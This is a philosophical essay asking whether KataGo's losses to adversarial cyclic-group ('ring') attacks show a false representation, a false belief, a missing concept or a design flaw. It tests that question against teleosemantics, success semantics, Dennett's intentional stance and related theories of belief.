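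The comparison also suggests an answer, because the adviser has two thoughts about each application, that it has the feature and that it is therefore a good loan. If the loan fails, only the second was false. A network with dozens of layers can have separate states that correspond to these two thoughts. An early channel might carry the running total correctly, while a later one, or the ownership output, wrongly predicts that the ring survives. Neander's theory suits early channels, close to the board, and Millikan's suits states close to the output. Their disagreement over the assumed signal would then depend partly on where in the network that signal is.

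### What follows from the shortage of rings

Dead rings were so rare in self-play that training had almost no chance to correct the signal. Suppose the network treats them exactly like other groups with high totals, and 999 in 1000 of these groups survive. Training stops adjusting the signal once it matches that rate, so the network gives every such group, including the dead ring, a 99.9 percent chance of survival. This case most favors reading the signal as "looks like groups that survived in self-play", because 99.9 percent is the correct survival rate for groups of this type, and the dead ring is among the one in 1000 that die.

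But the same defence would excuse any error that training did not correct. Someone who identifies edible mushrooms by colour alone may be right 999 times in 1000, but they are still wrong about the poisonous one. The figure describes all the groups that the network treats alike, but later layers use it to decide what to do about this particular group.

The shortage affects "alive or a ring" differently. Training never rewarded the network for a high signal on a dead ring that its owner went on to lose, so selection gives no support to including such rings in the content. The rings on which it did reward a high signal were mostly safe, and "alive" already covers those. A sceptic can answer that training didn't exclude dead rings either, and that the signal has no content where its history gives no guidance. Cappelen and Dever mention a similar worry, that teleosemantics struggles with thoughts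 about things that played no part in a creature's evolution. But the signal can be compared to a thermometer outside its range. If the thermometer shows −40 degrees when the temperature is −60, most people would call the reading wrong.

Nicholas Shea's theory deals with the sceptic more directly. Landau and Keren recommend it for neural networks because it lets functions come from learning and feedback as well as evolution. They illustrate it with the Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes. On older teleosemantic theories, the copy has no thoughts because it has no history. Shea grants that it starts without settled content, but says it can acquire content once feedback begins to stabilize what it does. A network with random weights starts in a similar position, but by 2022 KataGo had received feedback from millions of games.

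According to Shea, a state represents the condition whose connection with it best explains how the system succeeded at its task. When the signal was high, playing elsewhere succeeded because the groups were alive. Their high totals matter to the explanation only because groups with high totals tend to be alive. Changing the content to "alive or a ring" would explain no further success. So the signal means "alive", and it is false when the group is a dead ring.

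Of the theories here, Shea's gives the clearest reason to call KataGo's error a misrepresentation, but this depends on what KataGo's task is. If the task is to win against strong opponents, tracking living groups explains its success. If the task is to predict how self-play ends, tracking groups that a copy of KataGo fails to capture explains its success just as well, and these may include some dead rings.

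### Whether retraining corrected the signal or changed its meaning

Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that trains a program to predict which borrowers will default on their loans. The programmers later change the feedback so that the penalty for each mistake matches the bank's loss. The program now makes more mistakes about who will repay, but it avoids the expensive ones. One can say that it has become less accurate, or that its "yes" used to mean "safe from default" and now means "safe from costly default", in which case it isn't making more mistakes.

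KataGo's judgments of rings improved after it was trained on them, which raises the same question in reverse. If the signal is about whatever the network responds to, the old signal was about the running total and the new one is about something more complicated, so training replaced one true signal with another without correcting any error. If content depends on feedback, the signal meant the same thing throughout and became more accurate.

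The second description fits KataGo better than it fits the bank. The bank's programmers changed what counted as a mistake, whereas Wu kept the same targets and changed which positions the games started from. The penalty still compared the network's prediction with what happened to the stones, so training could change the network's predictions about rings only where they disagreed with the results. Anyone who holds that the old signal was true has to explain why the usual penalty for a wrong prediction removed it.

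Self-play complicates this because each new network played a copy of itself, not of its predecessor. If the signal means "survives against a copy of me", the opponent it refers to gets better at capturing rings as the network does. A dead ring that was safe from the 2022 network might not be safe from its successor, so the same signal value could have been true in 2022 and false a year later. The feedback changed more in the nine rounds of adversarial training. Almost a fifth of those games were against opponents whose whole plan was to capture a ring, so "survives in training games" came to include surviving such attempts, and the comparison with the bank is closer there.

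## Success semantics: reading content off what makes actions succeed

In success semantics, a state's content is the condition under which the action that the state causes would succeed, regardless of how the state came about.

Success semantics comes from an idea Frank Ramsey sketched in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). He imagined a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and wastes a meal if they aren't. Ramsey suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because its usefulness depends on exactly that. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, points out that Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs, and excluded those that people consciously express in words. This restriction doesn't prevent us from applying the idea to KataGo.

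J. T. Whyte turned the remark into a general theory in 1990. People act on beliefs and desires together. Someone who wants biscuits and believes they are in the cupboard will open the cupboard. On Whyte's theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire" by the action that the belief and the desire would together cause. The word "any" matters. Someone with the same belief who wants to keep the biscuits from the children will lock the cupboard, and this also works if the biscuits are inside. If $a(B,D)$ is the action that belief $B$ and desire $D$ would cause, a truth condition $p$ must satisfy

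$$p \;\Rightarrow\; a(B,D)\ \text{fulfils}\ D, \quad \text{for every desire } D$$

Many conditions pass this test, including "The biscuits are in the cupboard and it is Tuesday", so it is natural to choose the weakest of them. Ramsey's version already requires this, because he wanted the condition to be necessary as well as sufficient for the action's usefulness.

### From the chicken to the ring

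Suppose again that the 2022 network computes a signal for each group, that the signal is high for a ring in danger, and that a high signal leads KataGo to play elsewhere. KataGo aims to win, and most of its lead depends on the ring. Playing elsewhere achieves that aim only if the ring survives without another move, so a high signal means that the ring is safe to leave. The ring isn't safe to leave, so the signal is false.

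"Safe to leave" means something slightly different from "alive". At move 189 of the annotated game, KataGo could still have saved the ring, so a signal that meant "alive" would have been true. If the signal meant "safe to leave", it would have been false, and that error would explain why KataGo played elsewhere.

This derivation also rules out several meanings under which the signal was never wrong. "Safe, or a ring of the fatal kind" doesn't guarantee success, because KataGo loses when the group is a ring of that kind. A high running total of liberties doesn't guarantee success either, and the adversary may capture a ring that a copy of KataGo would fail to capture. It makes no difference how rare these cases were in training. Teleosemantic accounts depend on what training selected the signal for, but here it is enough that the action fails.

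### Games that KataGo won with a trapped ring

If success determines content, KataGo's wins matter as much as its losses. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against KataGo in 50 games, with KataGo using a million visits per move, and the adversary lost nine. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, the adversary reached a position it would have won with best play by both sides. Each time, it trapped a ring of KataGo's stones and then made a mistake that let KataGo break out.

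In these five games, KataGo let its ring become capturable and won anyway. The team doesn't report KataGo's evaluations for these games, but a player who had seen the danger would normally have defended sooner, so the signal was presumably high. That signal was false if it meant "safe to leave", but true if it meant "this opponent will not capture it".

Both conditions seem to pass Whyte's test, because KataGo keeps its lead and wins if the opponent never captures the ring. "This opponent will not capture it" is the weaker condition, since it covers both the rings that nobody could capture and the five that the adversary could have captured but didn't. It therefore better fits Ramsey's requirement that the condition be necessary.

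Another of the team's experiments shows how much would then depend on the opponent's settings. For each of the five games, they took the last position from which the adversary could still force a win, and had the adversary predict KataGo's replies using searches of different lengths instead of the raw network alone.

| KataGo visits per simulated reply | Positions in which the adversary found the right move |
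|---|---|
| 1 (no search, as in the games) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

The test covers one move in each game, and the adversary might have made another mistake later. But the board was the same in every row. If the signal meant "this opponent will not capture it", its truth in two of the positions could depend on whether the adversary simulated ten visits or one.

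A belief can have that kind of content. For example, a poker player may believe that one particular opponent will fold. But the poker player is relying on something about the opponent, while KataGo's network receives almost no information about who is playing. Nanay discusses the case of slapping Cary Grant, which was the stage name of Archibald Leach. A person who slaps one slaps the other with the same movement, so Nanay concludes that the state guiding the hand represents where the face is and how it is turned, but not whose it is. By the same reasoning, the state behind KataGo's move represents the board but not the opponent.

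Whyte's word "guarantees" supports the same conclusion, provided that the truth condition has to be a fact about the position when KataGo moves. The opponent could still play anything then, so a fact about the stones guarantees the ring's survival only if the ring survives every reply. "This opponent will not capture it" is a fact about how the rest of the game will go, and it nearly restates that KataGo's move will work. If such facts could be truth conditions, the state behind any action could mean "this will work", and we would learn nothing about the ring.

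With this choice, Ramsey's link between truth and usefulness holds in only one direction, because KataGo had a false state in five games and still got what it was aiming for. That is tolerable, since people also succeed by luck. A more serious problem is that the standard of "every reply" comes from the definition of life in Go, which assumes best play, and not from anything KataGo did. And if we apply the standard to the whole game, no fact about the ring meets it, because KataGo can have a safe ring and still lose by blundering afterwards or having misjudged another group.

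### A system with nearly one aim

Success semantics needs more than one desire to separate a belief from the desire it acts with. On the search's scale from −1 to 1, a move with a 99 percent chance of winning is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

Now suppose KataGo's aim is to lose, and an output of 0.99 means a 99 percent chance of losing. The move is still worth 0.98, and KataGo plays the same games. On this perverse interpretation, a high signal means the ring is doomed, and leaving the ring alone is a sensible way to lose. The 41 games the adversary won at a million visits were then among KataGo's rare successes.

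Nobody would accept this interpretation, since it makes KataGo fail at its aim in almost every ordinary game. But Whyte's principle doesn't exclude it, because the principle only relates the content of beliefs to the content of desires, and something else has to determine the content of one or the other.

Whyte starts from a few basic desires. Roughly, the content of a basic desire is the outcome that ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Food ends hunger, and the hungry animal becomes more likely to repeat what got it the food. KataGo fits this account poorly. A win doesn't end any state inside KataGo, and it doesn't directly reinforce the moves that led to it, because the policy output learns from the search and not from the result. Taking KataGo's aim from the search code is simpler, but then the aim comes from Wu, who wrote the code.

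The search's smaller reward for a larger margin gives KataGo a second aim. For a game that ends with a margin of $x$ points, the search assigns the value

$$u(x) = \pm 1 + c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where the first term is the win or loss, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ is an adjustable weight, which Wu set to 0.5 and later 0.4 in his main run. Suppose that KataGo expects to win by 150 points and that losing the ring would reduce this to 50. KataGo wins either way, but with $c = 0.4$ the result is worth 1 if the ring survives and about 0.65 if it doesn't. If losing the ring turned the win into a 50-point loss, the result would be worth about −1.38.

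KataGo's extra aim of winning by as much as possible helps to distinguish "the ring is safe to leave" from "KataGo is winning". When the KGS bot lost its ring to Pelrine but won the game, leaving the ring was compatible with winning, but not with winning by as much as possible. Only the ring's safety would have guaranteed both. A researcher could build on this by running the same network with different weights on the two aims. A player in the forum thread *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (Life in 19x19, 2022) names several KataGo settings that appear to control these weights. If a high signal led KataGo to leave the ring both when only winning counted and when only the margin counted, the ring's safety would be the natural common condition for success.

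Changing the komi has a similar effect, since each komi gives Black a slightly different margin to aim for. Another player in the thread suggests looking for the komi at which KataGo rates the game as even. On the matched boards, this would express the network's error in points. If the even komi fell by 100 points when one stone broke the ring, although the true score changed by at most one, at least one of the two evaluations would be wrong by about 50 points or more. But Wu drew the komi in training from a narrow range around 7, and even the unusual values used in 5 percent of games stayed between −23 and 37. A large ring can be worth far more than that, so the test would often need komi values outside the training range.

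Changes of rules and board size help less. Wu varied both during training, along with the number of free moves Black received at the start. These changes affect which moves work, so they can show whether the signal keeps tracking safety in different conditions, but the aim is still to win.

These variations don't exclude the perverse interpretation either. If we also reverse the sign of the predicted margin and assume that KataGo prefers a large loss to a small one, the arctan term gives the same values as before. Someone who already knows that KataGo is trying to win can use changes of margin and komi to narrow down what its states are about, but those changes don't establish what it is trying to do.

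### States that come in degrees

KataGo's outputs are numbers, which creates another difficulty for success semantics. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes Ida, who believes something with strength 0.5. She will take a free bet that pays $500 if the belief is false, so the action based on her belief succeeds when the belief is false.

The same can happen with a ring. Suppose the signal gives the ring an even chance of surviving without another move, and the game is close. In one position KataGo defends the ring, which wins if the ring was in danger and loses if it was safe, because the defensive move wasted a turn. In another position a move elsewhere is worth more, so KataGo leaves the ring undefended and wins only if it was safe. No single fact about the ring's safety makes both moves succeed.

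One could answer by asking what the signal makes KataGo do when the signal is strongest, and assigning it that content at every strength. This would be a small step for the games against the adversary if the signal was strong in them. KataGo was usually almost certain of winning those games, but that estimate comes from the value output, and nobody has measured how strong the assumed signal was.

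### Other beliefs and unforeseen obstacles

A true belief rarely guarantees success by itself. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, objects that a person who is right about one fact may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that misdirects her action. KataGo could judge its ring correctly and still lose because it misjudged a different group.

The usual reply treats the contents of beliefs like unknowns in simultaneous equations. The belief about the biscuits combines with different beliefs to produce many actions, and its truth condition is what it contributes to all of them. With KataGo, a researcher could put the same ring on hundreds of boards that differed elsewhere, keep those on which the other groups' status was certain, and see which fact about the ring separated the successes from the failures. The experiment is much easier than it would be with a person, because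 KataGo's weights stay fixed and it can start afresh on every position.

Robert Brandom's objection, in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994), is harder to answer. Even if all the beliefs behind an action are true, the action can fail because of something the agent has no belief about. A person whose beliefs about the biscuits are all true may still fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. The gift attack on KataGo has much the same structure, since the raw network's output didn't reflect the repetition rule that decided the game. If no state in the network covered the rule, KataGo could have lost without any of its states about groups being false. Likewise, the network might have no state about the ring's safety. It would then leave the ring alone because nothing prompted it to defend, and the failure would be due to ignorance rather than error.

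Whyte answers that people who act also believe that nothing will prevent them from succeeding. If the cupboard is locked, that belief is the false one. Nanay argues that no definition of this "no-impediment" belief saves the theory. If it is whatever belief a person needs in order to act, it is at most the belief that they have a chance, since people often try things without being sure they will work. That belief can be true even when the action fails. If it is instead whatever further belief must be true for success to be guaranteed, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the theory becomes empty. Brandom makes the same point about emptiness.

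KataGo's value output looks like a no-impediment belief, since a high value could mean that nothing on the board will stop KataGo from winning. But under the empty definition, every lost game would contain a false state, even one lost by a program that moves at random. We could then no longer use the theory to distinguish a player that is wrong from one that only plays badly.

### Nanay's weaker theory

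Nanay gives up the guarantee and limits the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that directly guide an action, such as the one that determines how far someone reaches for an apple. He doesn't consider these beliefs. Someone who has just taken off distorting goggles throws a basketball to the wrong side and gradually corrects the throw, although their beliefs about where the basket is don't change. So even if his theory applied to KataGo, it would show at most that KataGo has a false representation, not a false belief.

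On Nanay's account, a pragmatic representation is correct under the condition that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. The million-visit games fit the first part of this account. In at least 46 of the 50 games, the adversary had a won position at some point, and KataGo won only five of those, or 11 percent. In the other four, as far as Pelrine's analysis shows, KataGo was never in a lost position, and it won them all. KataGo therefore did much better when its ring was never fatally trapped, although four games are very few and the difference partly follows from the definition of a won position.

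A stricter requirement is that the condition should help regardless of what else the agent represents. A safe ring makes KataGo more likely to keep the ring while playing elsewhere, but it doesn't make a win more likely if KataGo is about to lose everything else. Nanay makes the same distinction between grasping an apple and lifting it. Correctly representing the apple's position and size helps a person grasp it regardless of their other ideas, but helps them lift it only if they know how to lift apples. Applied to KataGo, the requirement ties the signal to whether the ring survives, which is the content we were looking for.

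The difficulty is that KataGo's search has no separate goal of keeping the ring. It compares moves by their expected effect on the result and margin of the whole game, so "keeping the ring while playing elsewhere" is an observer's description. Raising the probability of success is also a weak test of content. KataGo is more likely to keep its ring against an opponent who has never heard of the ring attack, but the signal doesn't mean that the opponent hasn't heard of it. Nanay could exclude this condition by holding the opponent fixed, but would then have to say which opponent. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that revisions of the theory, including Nanay's, leave its main problems unsolved.

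### What the theory has to borrow

Under success semantics, the signal can count as false if we assume the aim of winning and the requirement that the ring survive every reply. The aim comes from Wu's code. The requirement could come from the rules of Go or from what people use KataGo for, which includes judging positions against best play.

KataGo trained by playing against itself, so a hybrid theory might use those games to determine the opponent and success to determine the content. But the signal would then mean "safe to leave against a copy of KataGo", which brings back the self-play defence.

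Whyte's and Nanay's versions of the theory also require an internal state that causes the action, and only experiments that alter the network's activations could show that KataGo has one. Ramsey didn't look for a separate state inside the chicken when he called its actions a belief. On his approach, KataGo's habit of leaving endangered rings undefended is enough for a false belief of the simplest kind.

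## Whether the error is a false belief, a missing concept or a malfunction

If Ramsey's chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous, KataGo can believe that its ring is safe to leave undefended. Many philosophers would call neither state a belief, and the lost games fit two other descriptions. KataGo may lack the concept needed to have any view of the ring, just as someone who has never heard of castling has no false belief about when it is legal. Or a mechanism that works well on ordinary groups may give a bad result on a ring, as a kitchen scale does under a suitcase, without KataGo believing anything.

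### What KataGo would have to lack

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which describes retraining the 2022 network in nine rounds, comes closest to saying that a concept is missing. It states that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. The feature is the cyclic shape, which the programs still failed to represent after training on many positions where it decided the game.

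KataGo could lack the concept of a ring and still falsely believe that a particular ring-shaped group is safe, just as a child with no concept of a mammal can believe that a whale is a fish. The belief requires some notion of a group and of safety, but not of a ring. The missing concept might explain the false belief, since a player who doesn't distinguish rings from other groups has no reason to look at them more carefully.

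The team seems to accept that the networks have some notion of safety, since they suggest that self-play may have taught the networks to assess a group's vulnerability in a way that fails badly on rings. "Fail to represent" also can't mean that nothing in the network responds to a ring, because closing the ring changes channels M4 and K15. The claim is more plausible if it means that the network doesn't treat rings as a single kind of thing. What the networks learn about one ring attack doesn't carry over smoothly to the next, whereas a person who can beat one can probably beat them all.

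If KataGo lacks the concept of life, though, it has no belief about whether the ring is alive. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that programs this strong would learn what liberties, live groups and dead groups are, because much of the author's own progress as a player had come from learning to recognize them. It concludes that the programs learned something similar that was good enough for their training games. KataGo may almost have the concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have so many miscalibrations that an attacker can always find another.

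The retraining results fall between these possibilities, since new attacks kept working but became harder to find. The two-headed dragon fools people who know what a living group is, so having a concept can't require getting every case right. But once someone points out the two shared eyes, these people can usually see why the dragon lives and apply the lesson to a dragon of another shape. KataGo's retrained networks only partly extended what they had learned to new cases.

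### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's theory of belief requires very little of a believer's internal workings. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts as a believer any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably, in many different situations, by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on them. He calls this the intentional stance. It works for people, and also for a clam that stays shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. Dennett even includes a thermostat that comes to believe the room is warm enough.

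Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with a chess computer. We could predict its moves from the physics of its parts (the physical stance), from its program (the design stance), or by asking which move is best (the intentional stance). The best chess computers were already too complicated for the first two methods, so Dennett thought a person's best hope of beating one was to treat it like an intelligent human opponent.

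The intentional stance at first leads us to the wrong prediction about rings. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with all the truths that matter to its goals and are available from its experience. At move 189 of the annotated game, KataGo had the whole board as input, so we should credit it with knowing that the ring needed a move and predict that it would defend the ring, but it played elsewhere.

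Dennett allows false beliefs, but he requires a story about how each one arose, in which most of the surrounding beliefs are true. A man who falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. KataGo's story could start with a miscount of the ring's liberties or eyes. It would still be right that its stones are connected, that the stones inside are too weak to live on their own, and that it is far ahead everywhere else. Given the false belief, playing elsewhere is reasonable, and we can again predict KataGo's moves from the intentional stance. A human attacker can rely on this prediction without knowing anything about neural networks.

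Dennett also describes a chess program's designer saying of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the rival program meant anything like that, but the remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Cummins (1986) discusses this example at length in *Inexplicit Information*. Saying that KataGo "thinks rings are safe" is a similar remark. Nobody has found a state in KataGo with that content, but its opponents can count on it to leave the ring undefended.

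On Dennett's theory, KataGo doesn't need such a state. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that copy a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same behaviour by a different computation. The beliefs we attribute to Mary predict the actions of all three equally well. Similarly, the team's transformer and the convolutional 2022 network may evaluate rings in quite different ways, but both leave them undefended, so the intentional stance attributes the same false belief to both.

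### Comparing the predictions

Dennett suggests that an opponent should take the intentional stance toward a machine, and that a person redesigning it should take the design stance. An opponent would say "KataGo believes the ring is safe", while a designer would say "KataGo overcounts liberties on rings". The two descriptions lead to different predictions.

| Situation | "Believes the ring is safe" | "Overcounts liberties on rings" | What happened |
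|---|---|---|---|
| White surrounds the ring | plays elsewhere | plays elsewhere if the race depends on liberties | plays elsewhere |
| One stone breaks a dead ring and the group stays dead | no reason to change its evaluation | evaluation changes | evaluation changes dramatically |
| The ring has at most three liberties, as KataGo's input shows | plays elsewhere | no clear prediction | plays elsewhere |
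| KataGo trains on some kinds of ring | learns that rings can die and defends them all | defends them all if training corrects the count | defends familiar rings and loses others |

The one-stone edits favour the designer's description. A belief that the ring is safe doesn't explain why KataGo's evaluation changes when one stone changes colour and the group's status stays the same. We could add that KataGo believes closed groups are safer than open ones, but nobody would have thought to add this without the experiment or a theory of how the network works.

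Dennett expects predictions from the intentional stance to become cumbersome for imperfect systems. If a creature followed a rule of logic on some subjects and not on others, we would have to replace the rule with a separate one for each subject. As such corrections accumulate, we end up using the design stance instead. KataGo's retraining has a similar effect. To predict how the network plays after nine rounds of retraining, we would have to list the kinds of ring it believes to be dangerous, and the list would follow its training history more closely than anything on the board.

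A miscount of eyes explains the three-move traps better than a miscount of liberties does. This favours attributing a false belief to KataGo, because "believes the ring is safe" covers both kinds of miscount. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", which allows talk of beliefs only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. The condition is meant to exclude thermostats, presumably because one simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. KataGo meets the condition if it miscounts liberties and eyes by separate mechanisms, since the false belief then unifies their effects. If one faulty count explains every lost ring, talk of belief adds nothing. So even on this version of Dennett's approach, whether KataGo has a false belief depends partly on the network's internal workings.

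### Miscalculation and incomprehensible mistakes

Stich thinks that Dennett's assumption of rationality rules out ordinary slips in reasoning. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change for a quarter, our first thought is that he isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents. Stich also imagines an astronaut who makes a mistake while working out a setting by hand and so comes to have a false belief about what the setting should be. In this case, one explanation includes both a slip and a false belief.

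If we think of belief this way, overcounting liberties is compatible with believing that the ring is safe. KataGo would have the false belief because it overcounted. The table would then compare a cause with its effect, and we would expect the cause to predict more about small changes to the board.

Stich also describes where we have trouble attributing beliefs. We attribute beliefs to others by putting ourselves in their place, so we manage well with mistakes we could imagine making. He contrasts these with the case of Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If Otto fails to do so, he can't excuse himself by saying that he knew the plan and saw the light but it never occurred to him to give the order. Unless he has some hidden motive or belief, we can't imagine being irrational in this way, and we begin to doubt that the ordinary concept of belief applies to him.

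KataGo's blunders look like Otto's, but if Wu's hypothesis is right, the underlying mistake is more like the boy's. KataGo's input shows that a huge group has at most three liberties, the opponent is closing in, and KataGo plays a small move on the other side of the board. Players call these games shocking because no person of KataGo's strength would do this. Yet it is easy to imagine a person making the mistake Wu proposes. Someone who walks round a circular fence counting the posts, and forgets to mark the first one, will count some of them twice. The comparison with the boy fits the games with many liberties better than the three-move traps, where an attentive player would see the capture coming.

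### What the state must do to count as a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have the representations, but leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. KataGo, by contrast, plays to win in every game, but researchers have yet to establish that it has an internal representation of the ring's safety.

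Cummins argues that a disposition isn't enough for knowledge or belief. A chess program that contains the instruction to bring out the queen if it is early in the game will act as if it believed that it should. But the program only executes the instruction, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch," and the belief was the programmer's. For Cummins, knowledge or belief requires at least a representation that exists in the running system, serves as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed against evidence.

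By Cummins's standard, KataGo could believe that a particular ring is safe, but not that rings in general are safe. The general claim would have to be in the weights, which KataGo executes, and Cummins doesn't count what a program executes as a belief. The claim about a particular ring could be a belief because the network computes new activations for every position. Cummins similarly says that his chess program's record of where the pieces stand has a role close to that of belief.

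He also considers a case in which the program's early queen moves are a flaw, although neither the program nor its designer thinks the queen should come out early. If strong opponents regularly lure the queen out, the early moves come from the program's other tactics interacting with their play, and the goal of bringing out the queen is really the opponents'. Something like this explains why KataGo builds rings, since the adversary arranges the board so that building one is reasonable. It doesn't explain why KataGo judges the ring safe, because the network makes the same mistake on boards that researchers set up by hand.

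A researcher could test whether this judgment serves as a premise by checking KataGo's ownership predictions for the stones around the ring. Suppose that the white stones around a dead black ring can survive only by capturing it. If the ring were safe, those white stones would be lost, so a network that reasons from the ring's safety should predict that Black will own their points. If KataGo instead predicted that both the ring and the white stones would survive, it would not be drawing this consequence from its judgment of the ring. Nobody appears to have published this test.

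Stich sets a stricter condition of the same kind. In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), he distinguishes beliefs from states that contribute to them but are cut off from most of a person's reasoning, such as those that store the grammar of one's native language. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, a colleague's theory is wrong. If she also believes the rule does belong to it, she will infer that the theory is wrong. If the rule is only stored in the part of her mind that processes speech, she won't make that inference. Stich adds that people normally have conscious access to their beliefs but not to these other states.

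No evidence suggests that KataGo has conscious access to anything, so it fails that part of the test. The evidence on inference is mixed. The assumed signal for the ring's safety would affect the value and the policy, and through them the search, which takes the ring into account along with the rest of the board. But the three-move traps suggest that the network doesn't connect the low liberty count in its input with the judgment that the ring is safe. A sceptic can compare this with the linguist, who has the rule stored but draws no conclusions from it. A believer can reply that a group with few liberties isn't always in danger, since two eyes make it safe.

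### Knowing that one can be wrong

Donald Davidson argues in "Rational Animals" (1982) that having any belief requires the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be false. His example is a person who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The person is surprised because he sees the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. Davidson thinks only creatures with language can grasp this contrast, so he denies that dogs have beliefs.

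KataGo's estimate of its winning chances can collapse from one turn to the next, as suddenly as the coin owner's belief did. But as far as is known, KataGo does not mark the earlier estimate as a mistake. Its search averages favourable and unfavourable evaluations and replaces the old number with a new one. During training, a program written by Wu compares the network's predictions with results, but the network only receives the changed weights. By Davidson's standard, KataGo therefore has no beliefs, true or false.

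If beliefs required language, a mouse would have none, which many people find hard to accept. Dennett points out that if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, everyone knows which way it will go. He also imagines a mouse that learns to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone moved the bar an inch further away, the mouse would take a fifth step rather than jab its nose into the air. It learned to reach the bar, so we can attribute to it a belief about where the bar is without relying on language.

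KataGo generalizes well against ordinary attacks, finding good answers in positions it has never met. The retrained networks seem to have learned only particular cases of cyclic groups (rings of stones), because they beat the adversary they trained against but lose when the next one changes the stones inside the ring.

Colin Allen's "Animal Concepts Revisited" (1999) proposes a test that falls between Dennett's and Davidson's in strictness. On his account, we have good reason to say that an animal has a concept if it can tell things that fall under it from things that don't, detect some of its own mistakes, and learn from them to do better. KataGo meets much of this test for the concept of a safe group. It usually tells safe groups from dead ones, and a long search exposes many of the network's mistakes about rings. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported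 a dramatic shift in the network's predictions for many ring positions in the first two months of training on them, though some cases were harder to learn.

However, detecting the mistakes and learning from them happen in different systems. The training run learns, whereas the program that plays a match has fixed weights. It can correct its evaluation of a position by searching, but it retains nothing from one game to the next, so Pelrine could beat the same bot many times with the same trick. A mouse caught repeatedly in one kind of trap would become wary, but this program does not, so the intentional stance predicts KataGo's moves within a game much better than its behaviour over a series of games.

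Fixed weights alone don't rule out belief. A person who can no longer form new memories still believes that the cup in front of them is full, and reaches for it. They can also find out that it is empty and correct the belief, even if they forget the correction an hour later. Similarly, KataGo could have a false belief about a ring while choosing a move. The sceptic's better argument is that KataGo never seeks more evidence about the ring, because its number of search visits is fixed in advance.

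### Malfunction and real patterns

No part of KataGo broke down in these games. Dennett separates malfunction, in which a machine doesn't work as designed, from weaknesses in the design itself, and the ring error is a design weakness. The network behaved as training had shaped it to, but its training had included almost no positions of this kind. Whether the error also counts as a failure of function depends on the theory, since Millikan's account allows it more easily than Neander's.

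On this description, KataGo's state could misrepresent the ring without being a belief. An overloaded kitchen scale that shows five kilograms for a twenty-kilogram suitcase gives a false reading, though it has no beliefs. Someone who accepts Davidson's requirement for belief, or Stich's, can therefore still say that KataGo gets the board wrong.

Cameron Buckner questions whether errors like this are always plain mistakes. His paper "Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning" (2020) reviews experiments in which tiny changes to a picture fool image classifiers. The classifiers may be responding to features that people can't see but that help to predict what is in ordinary pictures. Buckner asks whether such features are genuine patterns that science could study or artefacts of how the networks process images, like the flares that a lens adds to a photograph.

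The error on rings could come from a genuine pattern or an artefact. If the network learned that a complete wall round enemy stones usually belongs to a safe group, it learned a genuine pattern, because the few large rings in ordinary games are mostly safe. People can see this pattern easily, unlike the features in Buckner's image examples. If the network instead adds up running totals, its count of 48 liberties for a six-liberty ring is an artefact. The extra 42 come from totals going round the loop and correspond to nothing on the board.

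Buckner's argument defends an image classifier better than it defends KataGo. People supply the labels for pictures, so one can ask why their categories should be the standard for a network that detects other useful patterns. But the rules of Go determine whether White can capture a ring. A genuine pattern would explain why the network expected the ring to survive, and would make that expectation reasonable for a player with its experience. The judgment about this ring would still be false if it is a judgment about best play.
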